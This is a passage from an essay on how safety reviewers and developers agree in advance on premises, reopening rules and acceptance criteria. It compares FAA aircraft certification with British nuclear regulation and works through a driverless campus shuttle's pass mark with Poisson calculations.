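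The remedy also relies on people being able to interrupt an argument, discuss one of its premises and carry on. There is little empirical research on whether this helps. Angiolini (2024), in *An Interdisciplinary Study of Subdiscussions in Children-Adult Argumentative Interactions*, analysed about 32 hours of video from a kindergarten in Italian-speaking Switzerland. The children, aged three to six, often questioned the premises of other people's arguments. Teachers did not always respond, because they had a class to manage or thought the child was derailing the conversation. When a sub-discussion did reach a conclusion, it usually helped to resolve the main discussion, which then tended to continue undisturbed. Kindergarten conversations are very different from safety reviews, and the sub-discussions that reached a conclusion may have been the easy ones. Still, the study gives some reason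 to think that interruptions are less disruptive than the person in charge may suppose.

The remedy's main weakness for a safety review is its timing. Krabbe would leave the details of testing until the argument needs them, which is sensible in a conversation about dolphins. In a review, the contractor may have its results by then, and each side can see which version of a test favours it. The choice between one injury rate and two is such a detail. The parties should therefore settle early anything that one of them could exploit after seeing the results, even if they will not need it for months.

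### Sorting the shuttle's entries

On this principle, the thirteen entries fall into three groups.

| Treatment | Entries | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fix first | Vehicle and software (1), loop and conditions (2), meaning of "catastrophic" (5), calculation of injury rates (7), tolerable rate and pass mark (8 and 9), raw data (10), results from other sites (11), burden of proof (12), reopening (13) | The claim is unclear without them, or a party could adapt them to the results |
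| Fix the procedure only | Reaction time (4), constant injury rate in term (6) | The parties can measure these and do not have to guess |
| Leave open | Where pedestrians can step into the road (3) | The present wording is cautious, so a mistake costs time and not safety |

The first group is large, but most of its entries can be stated in a sentence. The pass mark is the difficult entry, and the transport office has to supply it.

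The parties should remove the figure of two seconds from entry 4. They could agree instead to use the slowest reaction time in fifty timed drills, half of them held in the last hour of a shift. The contractor would then have to use whatever figure the drills produce. For entry 6, the parties should keep the monthly comparison of incidents, drop the assumption that the rate is constant, and decide beforehand how large a difference between months would count against a constant rate.

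Entry 3 can wait. If the university later fences off half of the loop, the contractor will probably ask to change the entry. Until it is changed, the shuttle will still be prepared for pedestrians in places they can no longer reach.

The list of hazards is not in the record, and the parties should not declare it complete by agreement. The specification for the Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw omitted a hazard, and the list would still have been incomplete if the reviewer had signed it.

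### When may a party reopen an entry?

Even a well-chosen entry can turn out to be wrong. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) examines when a party may withdraw something it has accepted. If people could admit a premise, wait for the conclusion and then question the premise, nobody could build an argument. But a person who never withdraws anything, even when faced with convincing arguments, is hardly reasonable. Krabbe proposes different rules for different kinds of commitment.

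An axiom holds throughout a discussion, and a party that withdraws it abandons that discussion. The shuttle's software version is an axiom because a new version requires a new review. A presumption is easier to withdraw, but the party withdrawing it must justify doing so. The pass mark and the method for calculating injury rates are presumptions. A party can withdraw a free concession without justification. For example, an assessor who has granted in passing that the tyres are new can later ask to see the receipt.

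Withdrawing a commitment also affects other commitments. Suppose the contractor argues that the rear axle is sound because the same axle lasted two years on another campus with similar roads. If the contractor withdraws the claim that the roads are similar, Krabbe's rules remove the whole argument, along with any reasons given for the similarity. The assessor is constrained too, because anyone who accepts all the premises of an argument, including the unstated ones, must accept its conclusion. An assessor who rejects the conclusion therefore has to withdraw at least one premise, and give a reason if that premise is a presumption.

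A party may not move a criterion merely because it dislikes the result. *Predicaments of the Concluding Stage* cites Mrs Hans, a character in a textbook exercise who runs a department at Harrods and opposes a plan to employ former prisoners. She admits that she has nothing more to say against the plan but says she still can't agree to it. An assessor who says "the shuttle passed, so the pass mark must be too lenient" is doing much the same.

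Sometimes an unwelcome result does reveal a bad criterion. Suppose the shuttle completes its hours without an injury, but its logs show forty emergency stops within a metre of a pedestrian. The assessor would be right to question a pass mark based only on injuries. Unlike Mrs Hans, this assessor has a reason that would hold even if the shuttle had failed, because injury counts leave out near misses.

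This test is not enough by itself. A contractor whose shuttle fails because of one sprained wrist might argue that sprains are too minor to count. That reason also holds whatever the result, but the contractor knew about sprains when it signed the record. A fair rule therefore also needs a trigger, such as new evidence or a change in the vehicle. A contradiction between two entries should count as a trigger too, since Krabbe holds that a party must withdraw something once somebody points out an inconsistency in its position.

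The parties should need less new evidence to reopen an entry, or to suspend the service, than to change the entry. Krabbe quotes the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, for whom a presumption stands until there is enough evidence to refute it. If the shuttle is already carrying passengers, acting only at that point is too late. Three slow drills may not refute an agreed reaction time, but they are a good reason to stop the service for a week while someone runs more drills.

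The present entry 13 lets either party reopen an entry whenever "new evidence bears on it", which would cover almost any drill or test. A better version might read:

> Either party may reopen an entry by giving written notice of new evidence, a contradiction between entries, or a change in the vehicle or the campus. In the notice, the party must explain what is wrong with the entry, and the explanation must hold whether the shuttle has passed or failed. The transport office may suspend the service in the meantime. If the parties do not agree within two weeks, the transport office decides. Only the transport office may change entries 8 and 9. After any change, the contractor lists every argument that relied on the old entry and recalculates the results that depended on it.

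An assessor who dislikes a result could still search for new evidence until they find some. The contractor may find this irritating, but the assessor would have to show what is wrong with the entry, and the search might uncover a real fault in the shuttle.

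## How do aviation and nuclear regulators fix the starting points?

The contractor and the assessor had to draw up their record from scratch because their city had never licensed a driverless vehicle. Aviation and nuclear regulators have standing procedures for this. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has many detailed rules and agrees with each manufacturer which ones apply to a new design. In Great Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces a general legal duty to reduce risk and discusses with each operator what that duty requires at a particular plant.

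### The certification basis

Before a new model of airliner can carry passengers, the FAA must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. To get one, the manufacturer must show that the design meets its certification basis, the list of rules and special conditions that apply to that design.

FAA records the list in an issue paper, a document that tracks one significant question between FAA and the applicant until it is answered. The issue paper for the certification basis is always numbered G-1. It has to justify the choice of rules, including the version of each one. FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), an order that is still active, explains how to write it.

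The version of each rule matters because the FAA keeps amending its rules. In 1970, for example, amendment 23 to the rules for large aeroplanes added a requirement to protect engine mounts from fire. A design whose certification basis stopped at amendment 22 would not have to meet it. If nobody wrote down the version, the applicant and the FAA could argue about a mount for months before noticing that they were using different versions.

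The certification basis also changes the claim under review. An aircraft manufacturer mostly has to show that its design complies with the listed rules, whereas the contractor has to show that the shuttle is "safe enough", a phrase somebody first has to define. FAA judged what risk was tolerable when it wrote the rules, so the parties don't have to do so again for every aircraft. FAA can still refuse to certify a compliant design if it has an unsafe feature, and it has a separate type of issue paper for such features.

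### How the applicant will show compliance

A second paper, G-2, covers what evidence would show that a design meets the rules. It sets out the applicant's responsibilities and contains a compliance checklist, which pairs each rule in the certification basis with the applicant's proposed method of compliance, such as a test or a calculation. G-3 covers noise and emissions, and G-4 covers the requirements of importing countries.

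Most methods are routine and need only a line in the checklist. If a design has unusual features that require a special method or special test conditions, the FAA writes a separate issue paper about the method. These are the most common issue papers.

The order includes a sample for an imaginary aircraft with titanium engine mounts. The rules require the mounts to be fireproof or shielded from fire, and "fireproof" means equivalent to steel. Hot titanium might not carry loads as well as hot steel. FAA's position in the sample is that the manufacturer must expose the mounts to a flame of 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit, plus or minus 50, for 15 minutes. For at least the first five minutes, the mounts must support the highest loads expected in flight, unless the manufacturer has a better estimate of the loads during a fire. After that, the manufacturer may assume the engine is off, and the mounts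 must support the loads FAA prescribes for a damaged aircraft. FAA will accept calculations of temperature and strength if the manufacturer has validated them.

This short paper covers several items on Krabbe's list. It defines "fireproof" for titanium, specifies which tests and calculations count, and supplies the premise that the engine will be off after five minutes. The manufacturer knows all this before it starts the fire test. In the sample, a dispute about the method had already delayed the imaginary aircraft's certification.

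When the FAA repeatedly issues the same paper to different projects, it treats the method as mature enough for published guidance. Later applicants therefore have more settled at the start than earlier ones did.

### When the rules do not fit the design

Aviation rules are written with particular aircraft in mind, so they may not adequately cover a design's novel or unusual features. When they don't, the FAA adds a special condition, a rule that applies only to that project. FAA staff draft it in an issue paper that explains the feature and why the existing rules are inadequate. The FAA then publishes the proposal for public comment.

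In a recent case, the company magniX applied in 2019 for a type certificate for two electric engines. The FAA had written its engine rules for engines that burn fuel, so they lacked standards for propulsion by an electric motor, its controller and high-voltage wiring. The FAA published proposed special conditions in November 2020 and the final ones in September 2021. One of the final conditions requires magniX to protect high-voltage wiring against arc faults, in which current jumps between conductors, and this requirement became part of the engines' certification basis.

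FAA limits its own use of special conditions. A special condition may demand only the level of safety that the existing rules were meant to achieve, and FAA may not use one to tighten the rules for a design with no novel features. This protects applicants from a reviewer who just prefers a stricter standard. FAA issues the condition even if the applicant has already complied or promises to comply voluntarily, because the certification basis should record exactly which requirements applied.

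Sometimes a sound rule exists, but the design cannot literally meet it. Suppose the city's bus rules require a mirror beside the driver, and the shuttle has no driver. The contractor might offer two cameras instead. In aviation, the applicant would have to request a finding of equivalent safety and supply the data, and FAA would decide whether the compensating features provide the safety that the rule intended. FAA publishes its reasoning in a memorandum, which also identifies what later owners of the design must preserve. Otherwise someone might later remove the cameras without knowing that the approval depended on them.

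### Putting disagreements on paper

The FAA introduced issue papers because it used to handle open questions in letters and conversations. It had no formal way to coordinate, so many disagreements emerged only late in a project. The FAA gives no figures for how often this happened or how much the papers have helped, but the explanation is plausible, since a manufacturer can change a drawing far more cheaply than a finished aircraft.

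A paper can go through four stages:

| Stage | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | A statement of the issue, with background |
| 2 | FAA's position |
| 3 | The applicant's position, usually in its own words |
| 4 | The conclusion, with the final requirements |

Most papers start at stage 2. Every version is dated, so both sides can tell which position is current. FAA tells its staff that identifying issues matters more at first than resolving them, and it expects some issues to appear only as engineers learn more about the design. New papers can begin at any time before FAA issues the certificate. FAA therefore returns to the opening stage when necessary rather than trying to complete it before the argument starts, much as Krabbe recommends with metadialogues.

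FAA staff try to reach agreement with the applicant, but FAA can write the conclusion without it. An applicant that does not comply gets no certificate, and the project stays open. Any further argument must include new information or a new proposal. FAA must then reply either that it will reconsider or that the conclusion stands. If FAA staff disagree among themselves, managers decide after considering everyone's views, and the applicant may ask for a formal meeting.

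FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Issue Resolution and Appeal Processes* (2023) added deadlines and appeals, which Congress had required after the two 737 MAX crashes. FAA and the applicant agree on milestones, and a missed milestone automatically goes to a manager. Applicants and FAA employees who worked on the matter can appeal FAA's choice of certification basis or its view of a method of compliance. Three experts who had no direct part in the decision review the appeal. They must report, among other things, how the alternatives compare in safety and whether anyone explicitly considered cost or delivery dates in the decision. If everybody meets the deadlines, a decision on the appeal takes about nine weeks. The appellant can then ask the FAA Administrator for a final review, but cannot challenge the result in court.

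The question about cost and delivery dates resembles the second task on Krabbe's list, which is to keep bargaining out of the discussion. Letting employees appeal also matters, because an FAA engineer might complain about a test that is too easy, while an applicant has no reason to.

### A general duty instead of a rulebook

British nuclear operators have no equivalent of the certification basis. Their main duty is to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means taking every measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. They choose how to do this and explain their choices in a safety case.

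The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by an independent panel led by the economist John Fingleton, calls this a goals-based approach rather than a rules-based one. Detailed rules are predictable and limit the regulator's discretion, while goals leave more room for innovation and encourage operators to take responsibility for safety. The difference comes from regulatory style rather than technology, since American nuclear regulation has also traditionally relied on rules. All large nuclear states mix the two styles to some extent, and even in Britain an operator must meet 36 licence conditions and fixed limits on radiation doses.

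Because ALARP is such a general goal, a developer could spend years on a design before finding out what ONR expects. ONR and two environmental regulators, the Environment Agency (EA) and Natural Resources Wales (NRW), therefore offer early engagement. Their current guidance, *Early regulatory engagement for new nuclear projects*, describes three tiers.

| Tier | What happens | What it produces | What it does not indicate |
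|---|---|---|---|
| One-day meeting | The developer presents its technology and plans, and the regulators explain the law and the routes to a licence | A written record of the discussion | That the developer is ready for the next tier |
| Workshops | Up to ten sessions of two to four hours on agreed topics, such as safety analysis | Written records and an agreed list of remaining concerns | That the project is ready for formal assessment or licensing |
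| Preliminary design review | The regulators review up to six submissions on agreed topics | A summary report with the regulators' comments and their confidence that the design can meet expectations | That a later application will succeed |

The process is voluntary, but developers who enter it cannot skip the first tier. The government checks each developer beforehand, the developer pays the regulators' costs, and the regulators expect to turn some developers away after the first day.

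In a preliminary design review, the regulators explain their expectations for a topic four weeks before the developer submits anything on it. They comment within four weeks of the submission, the developer responds within another two weeks, and the parties meet two weeks later to discuss any unresolved issues. This order is sensible because the developer learns what the regulators expect before it presents its evidence.

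The regulators used to have more control over the topics. ONR's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) required them to include any known technical problem with the type of reactor, such as the lack of a disposal route for waste from molten-salt-cooled reactors. The current guidance has no such requirement. It tells the developer to select the topics that present the greatest risk to the project, and the regulators then agree on them. A developer that wants good news for its investors has some incentive to choose less risky topics.

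After early engagement, a reactor developer can ask for a generic design assessment, which examines a design before anyone has applied to build it at a specific site. The regulators therefore work from an explicit assumption about the site, the generic site envelope, a set of characteristics within which the plant should be safe. If the real site falls outside the envelope, the applicant has to show that the plant is acceptable there, and may have to redesign it. The conclusions generally remain valid for ten years if the design and the standards have not changed substantially.

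The assessment is voluntary too. A table in ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) ranks the routes to a licence by the risk to the applicant's project. That risk is lowest for an applicant that has completed all three steps of the generic assessment, and very high for one whose design review starts only during licensing. ONR does not accept a proposal to enter licensing with no design review at all.

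### What the 2025 principles ask the parties to agree

UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025) comes closer to an agenda for the opening stage. The energy department published it in November 2025, after discussions with the nuclear industry, its regulators and the Ministry of Defence. The document contains one overarching principle and nine supporting ones, and creates no new legal requirements. At the start of a project, the operator and the regulators should:

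- agree on a programme of meetings before the key decisions
- agree on a record of those meetings, "to safeguard collective memory"
- identify any constraints that are absolute
- identify the scope and boundaries of the proposal, and the decisions the regulators will have to make
- identify the relevant good practice that is likely to apply.

Absolute constraints should have a separate entry because they apply however much compliance costs. For example, a plant that exceeds a legal dose limit breaks the law. Under ALARP, by contrast, the parties can argue about whether a further improvement is worth its cost. If they confuse the two, the operator may try to bargain over a limit or treat a target in the regulator's guidance as law.

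Relevant good practice consists of measures and standards that regulators have typically accepted in similar circumstances, including in other industries and countries. If a practice clearly fits, the operator can rely on it instead of justifying every detail from first principles. The operator can also copy an existing piece of equipment or a whole facility. It may choose another method if that method also reduces risk to ALARP. For the shuttle, a remote-stop system that regulators had accepted on similar roads elsewhere might count as relevant good practice.

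Relying on good practice is an argument from comparison, so it depends on whether the circumstances are really similar. The government insists that a practice must be "genuinely relevant", and accepts that for novel or high-risk designs it may be only a starting point for more detailed work. Good practice therefore settles fewer questions when the parties have little relevant experience.

Once the parties have agreed on a position, they should keep to it wherever possible unless circumstances change. This is especially useful in an industry whose projects can outlast the people working on them. Suppose an operator compares four cooling systems and explains its choice, and ONR accepts it. If a new inspector three years later would have chosen differently, that is no reason to start again, but a failure of the same system at a plant abroad would be. Under this principle, an agreed position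 is much like one of Krabbe's presumptions, which a party can withdraw only with a justification.

Under the principles, the regulator's judgement about compliance is also separate from its overall decision. ONR may find that an operator does not fully comply and still allow the project to continue past a hold point, where work stops until ONR is satisfied. In making that decision, it may consider the operator's history, for example. The operator should know beforehand which factors affect the judgement and which affect only the decision, or it will prepare arguments for the wrong one.

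### When is enough evidence enough?

Industry representatives who helped to draft the principles complained that it can be hard to decide when "enough evidence is enough". If nobody knows how much is enough, the operator adds another study or chooses a more cautious design than the risk warrants. According to the government, such caution has sometimes increased other risks. For instance, extra inspections of a nearly harmless component might expose workers to more radiation than they prevent.

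The industry has an interest in submitting less evidence, and the government refers to case studies without giving figures. But others have reached similar conclusions. In its interim report, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) noted that operators and regulators have trouble interpreting "reasonably practicable", and that this discourages challenge and debate. Its final report blames regulators for failing to define safety cases in proportion to the risk, and operators for failing to object. The UK government's *Chancellor letter to nuclear regulators and industry* repeats the finding that regulators can overreach and that companies too seldom challenge them.

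The principles only partly settle how much evidence is enough. Under them, evidence should be proportionate to the possible harm, and the parties should consider whether the risk would be hard to distinguish from those of everyday life. The parties should also try to agree on how much evidence is enough. This is reasonable, but it doesn't define when an engineer can stop gathering evidence. The parties could fix this by writing the stopping point into the agreed record. For a minor hazard, the entry might read: "One calculation by a recognised method is enough, unless the estimated harm exceeds this figure."

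The UK government has since gone further, promising in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to make safety cases shorter. It wants operators, not regulators, to identify relevant good practice, and expected revised guidance in December 2026. ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) reports that senior executives have committed to simpler safety cases, with new methods fully in use by mid-2027. A legal definition could settle some disputes in advance, but shorter safety cases will not if operators and regulators still disagree about what a safety case has to prove.

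### What each system settles

Both systems cover a good part of the agenda for an opening stage, but different parts.

| Matter to settle | US aviation | British nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The applicant shows compliance with each rule | The operator shows that it has reduced risk far enough |
| Operating context | Issue papers can fix the conditions in which the applicant must show compliance | The parties identify the scope at the start, and generic assessments use a site envelope |
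| Evidence standard | A proposed method for every rule | Relevant good practice where it exists, and otherwise discussion case by case |
| Risk tolerance | Mostly inside the rules | Fixed limits, plus a judgement about what is reasonable |
| Shared assumptions | No separate list | No separate list |
| Reopening | New issues, information or proposals | Changed circumstances or new information |
| Deadlock | FAA writes the conclusion, and the applicant can appeal within FAA | Second opinions and more senior staff, with statutory appeals as a last resort |

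The FAA's approach is better at settling early what evidence is needed. An aircraft manufacturer can look up any rule in the checklist and find its proposed method of showing compliance, whereas a nuclear operator may still be discussing how much analysis a hazard deserves when the safety case is nearly finished. The British approach handles unforeseen designs more easily, because the duty to reduce risk applies to a molten salt reactor as much as to a conventional one. The FAA, by contrast, had to write new rules before it could certify an electric engine.

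The American and British systems differ less in practice than on paper, because in both, each review informs later ones. The FAA's issue papers turn into published guidance, and British regulators' past decisions become relevant good practice.

Neither procedure includes a list of the assumptions the safety argument depends on. The FAA's form has headings for the issue, the background and each party's position, but none for assumptions. In the sample about titanium mounts, the assumption that the engine is off after five minutes appears in the middle of a paragraph about loads, where a reader checking only the strength of the mounts could easily miss it. The British principles call for a shared understanding of uncertainties, which is a good start, but not for a written record of what each side assumes. Assumptions about how quickly pilots would react mattered a great deal in the 737 MAX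 accidents.

The logic of the argument also gets little attention. The checklist pairs rules with methods but has no column for how several pieces of evidence combine. This matters less when the applicant has to show compliance with a list of rules, which can be taken one at a time. The omission is more serious for a nuclear safety case, which has to support a judgement about the whole plant.

### Does early agreement compromise the reviewer?

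A reviewer who helps choose the test may find it hard to criticise it later. The developer spends money based on what it heard in early meetings, and the reviewer knows this. By the time the formal assessment starts, a refusal would embarrass both. Even an honest reviewer can find it hard to tell people they have met with for two years that the advice was wrong.

The government's reply in *Ways of Working* is that regulators should limit contact with developers to "clearly identified and scoped" points and avoid unconstrained involvement, so that nobody mistakes a conversation for tacit approval before the formal assessment. The guidance on early engagement supports this with written records and statements of what each tier does not indicate.

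This is adequate for agreeing on a test in advance, but not for forecasting the result. Agreeing on a test does little harm to a reviewer's independence, because the design can still fail. It may even help, since the reviewer can point to the record when the developer presses for an easier test. The FAA is explicit that a closed issue paper means the requirement is final, not that the applicant has met it. By contrast, the preliminary design review ends with a report on the regulators' confidence that the design can meet expectations, and one stated aim of early engagement is to build that confidence. A disclaimer that the report does not predict success will not stop a developer from showing it to investors, or an assessor from feeling bound by it.

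The reply is also hard to reconcile with the principle that the parties should keep to earlier positions. If a regulator remarks in a workshop that a cooling system "looks sensible", it may be unclear whether that is advice or an agreed position. Under the principles, regulators should make clear whether what they share is advisory, but the principles don't specify how a remark becomes a position that the parties should maintain. To address this, each entry in the record could be marked either as advice, which binds nobody, or as an agreed starting point, which either side can reopen only with a reason.

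It would also help if the people who gave the early advice did not decide alone whether the design passes. The FAA excludes anyone directly involved in a decision from the panel that hears an appeal against it. The British principles suggest that a second opinion should come from a separate part of the organisation where appropriate, but somebody has to ask for one. Developers will ask when the regulator says no, but are unlikely to ask when it has been too generous, which is the case the objection is about.

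Pressure on the reviewer can also come from outside the meetings. The government plans to give ONR a statutory objective to further growth, climate and national security goals. *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026), by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, asks how much the reforms might reduce regulatory independence. A regulator with such an objective can still set a demanding test at the start of a project, but it may find the test harder to enforce at the end, when the reactor is late and the government wants the electricity.

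## How are risk tolerance and evidence standards turned into acceptance criteria?

Entry 9 in the shuttle's record still has no pass mark. If the transport office wrote "injuries must be very rare" there, the assessor could not use that wording to pass or fail the shuttle. An acceptance criterion is a test that a system or its safety argument must pass, stated in terms that someone can check. Like international standards, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the choice of criteria at the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risks.

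A usable criterion has four parts.

| Part | What the parties fix | In the shuttle's review |
|---|---|---|
| Harm measured | What to count, and per what | Serious injuries to anyone, per million kilometres |
| Limit | How much is too much | One |
| Confidence required | How strongly the evidence must rule out a worse figure | 95% |
| Accepted way of showing it | Which evidence and which calculation count | Driving on the loop with the current software, and one named statistical method |

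Risk tolerance determines the harm and the limit, and the evidence standard determines the confidence and the method. The other parts can change the result as much as the limit does, though public arguments about safety tend to concentrate on the limit. Suppose a sudden stop throws two passengers to the floor and each breaks a wrist. The contractor may count one event and the assessor two injuries, and they may disagree about whether a broken wrist is serious. The unit matters too. If the shuttle runs twice as often for the same number of passengers, passenger injuries per kilometre may halve although nobody's journey has become safer.

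### An absolute limit

The simplest kind of criterion is a fixed number. The FAA's rules for large aeroplanes require every catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives figures for these conditions and for less severe failures.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
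|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, the British aviation authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that roughly a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. It therefore aimed for less than one such accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total for a whole aircraft proved impractical, so the authority assumed an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, one in a billion per flight hour. The limit applies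 to each failure condition separately, so an aircraft with a hundred of them, all exactly at the limit, could still crash once in 10 million hours.

The FAA may accept a calculated probability of up to three in a billion as "on the order of" one in a billion. It sets no confidence level, but expects applicants to justify their assumptions, data sources and techniques.

### A band with ALARP in the middle

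British nuclear regulation uses an upper and a lower limit on risk. According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable for a worker, as is one above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for both. A risk between the limits is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it to as low as reasonably practicable.

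These figures cover risks from all sources. For radiation accidents alone, ONR sets the boundaries at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year for any individual, on or off the site. For accidents that would kill a hundred people or more, it sets them at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. Both measures are needed because a plant upwind of a large city could pose a tiny risk to each resident and still have an unacceptable chance of killing hundreds of them.

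The upper boundary is firmer for new plants than for existing ones. An existing plant may exceed it for a time if the operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term. ONR's inspectors should then look for a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible.

As an acceptance criterion, ALARP compares the cost of a safety measure with its benefit. Suppose a side camera would cost £60,000 over the shuttle's life and prevent, on average, a tenth of a serious injury. If the parties value preventing one serious injury at £250,000, the camera's benefit is £25,000 and it costs 2.4 times as much. The contractor must fit it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The camera is therefore required if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, but not if it means more than twice. British law doesn't set a multiple, so the parties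 can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the contractor must fit the camera.

American nuclear regulation has a similar principle, "as low as reasonably achievable", which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed abolishing in 2026. In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), the radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey said that the idea was fair but had created ambiguity, because people differ on what is reasonable. It had also led companies to adopt ever stricter protection.

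ONR limits that tendency by setting a lower boundary, below which inspectors should not ask for further improvements, even if some are technically possible. ONR has called these lower values "basic safety objectives" and now proposes to rename them "regulatory focus levels" in its consultation document (ONR, 2026). The draft would also raise several of the values. For people outside a site, the level would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The UK government had complained that the 0.02 figure led to expensive upgrades with no health benefit.

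ONR wants best estimates of risk when it compares a plant with the bands, because the original framework drew on real industrial data. Using a best estimate rather than an upper confidence bound can decide whether a system meets the limit. Suppose the shuttle has seriously injured one person in two million kilometres. The best estimate is 0.5 serious injuries per million kilometres, which is within a limit of one. But at 95% confidence, the record is compatible with a rate of up to 2.4, which is well above the limit.

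### Comparison with a reference

A comparative criterion takes its limit from something people already accept. In French transport, the GAMAB principle (*globalement au moins aussi bon*) requires a new system to be at least as good overall as comparable existing ones. Under such a principle, the transport office could require the shuttle to be at least as safe as the bus it replaces, without having to declare how many injuries are tolerable.

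The parties then have to agree on the bus's injury rate. If the bus has seriously injured two people in four million kilometres, the 90% confidence interval for its true rate is about 0.09 to 1.6 serious injuries per million kilometres. A contractor would like to use the top of that range and an assessor the bottom. They also need to agree on what "overall" means, because a shuttle that injures fewer passengers but more cyclists than the bus might still pass.

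Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a Statement of Safety Principles with two aims: authorised self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make the roads safer. The draft statement in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) adopts the lowest standard the Act allows, equivalence to careful and competent drivers. This standard is still higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

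Members of the public who discussed the phrase "careful and competent" in government workshops often found it ambiguous. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more definite benchmark, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The UK government considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Safety varies between types of road, and police collision records are incomplete. Results would also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. Better data exist in the United States, where Waymo had covered 56.7 million driverless miles by January 2025, with 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. But the government takes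 this mainly as evidence that the vehicles outperform average drivers, and warns that the results may not apply to other companies or to British roads.

The draft therefore describes behaviour instead. Its ten principles include detecting hazards proactively, adapting to the weather and not driving autonomously outside the vehicle's design limits. One principle would prevent a vehicle from improving average safety while putting cyclists or pedestrians at greater risk. Assessors can check much of this in simulators, on test tracks and on roads. The government assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. It offers no data to support this assumption, and the first real test will be the annual monitoring that the Act requires once vehicles are in use.

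The UK Government's draft safety principles for automated vehicles name a reference driver and the kinds of behaviour to check, but they don't set a level of confidence, so two assessors could watch the same test drives and reach different verdicts. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full regulatory framework.

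### Who has the authority to set the limit?

| | Binding requirement | Figure or standard | Status of the figure or standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | FAA, by regulation | FAA, in an advisory circular based on British practice | Not binding. Applicants may propose another method |
| Nuclear plants | Parliament, in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 | Health and Safety Executive (HSE), followed by ONR | Guidance for inspectors, without legal force |
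| Self-driving vehicles | Parliament, in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Secretary of State for Transport | Draft. Once final, the minister must have particular regard to it |

For aircraft and nuclear plants, the binding text uses phrases such as "extremely improbable" or "reasonably practicable", and guidance gives the numbers. Regulators can therefore update a number without new legislation, but this also leaves officials to decide how much risk the public should bear.

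HSE wanted the public to be part of that decision. It first published its account of tolerable nuclear risks in February 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. The account compared nuclear risks with others, and HSE invited comments and published the replies. More recently, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk, as NEI Magazine reported.

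The government has asked an expert panel to define the terms for the nuclear sector but is not changing the legal dose limits. The panel was due to report by June 2026. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. ONR intends to update its framework once it has the panel's findings, so the framework's figures may change.

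### The shuttle's pass mark

Suppose the transport office sets the shuttle's limit at one serious injury per million kilometres. A shuttle that ran at its top speed for ten hours every day would cover 73,000 kilometres a year, so the limit equals about one serious injury every fourteen years. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the same rate applies in term and vacation.

How far must the shuttle drive to show that it meets the limit? If serious injuries happen at random and independently, at a constant rate of *r* per million kilometres, then the chance of exactly *k* injuries in *T* million kilometres is

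e^(−rT) × (rT)^k / k!

The assessor asks how likely such a good record would be if the shuttle were exactly at the limit, so *r* = 1. The chance of no injuries is then e^(−T). For 95% confidence, this must be at most 5%:

e^(−T) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln 20 ≈ 3.0

The shuttle needs 3.0 million kilometres without a serious injury. If it has injured one person, the assessor instead needs the chance of at most one injury to be 5% or less:

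e^(−T) × (1 + T) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ 4.7

The same method gives the distances for other levels of confidence, in millions of kilometres:

| Serious injuries | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

A confidence of 95% means that a shuttle exactly at the limit would produce a record this good no more than 5% of the time, which is different from the shuttle having a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

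Suppose the contractor records two million kilometres without a serious injury. The confidence is 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. The shuttle passes if the transport office requires 80% and fails if it requires 90%. Either threshold is defensible, so the office should choose one before the driving starts.

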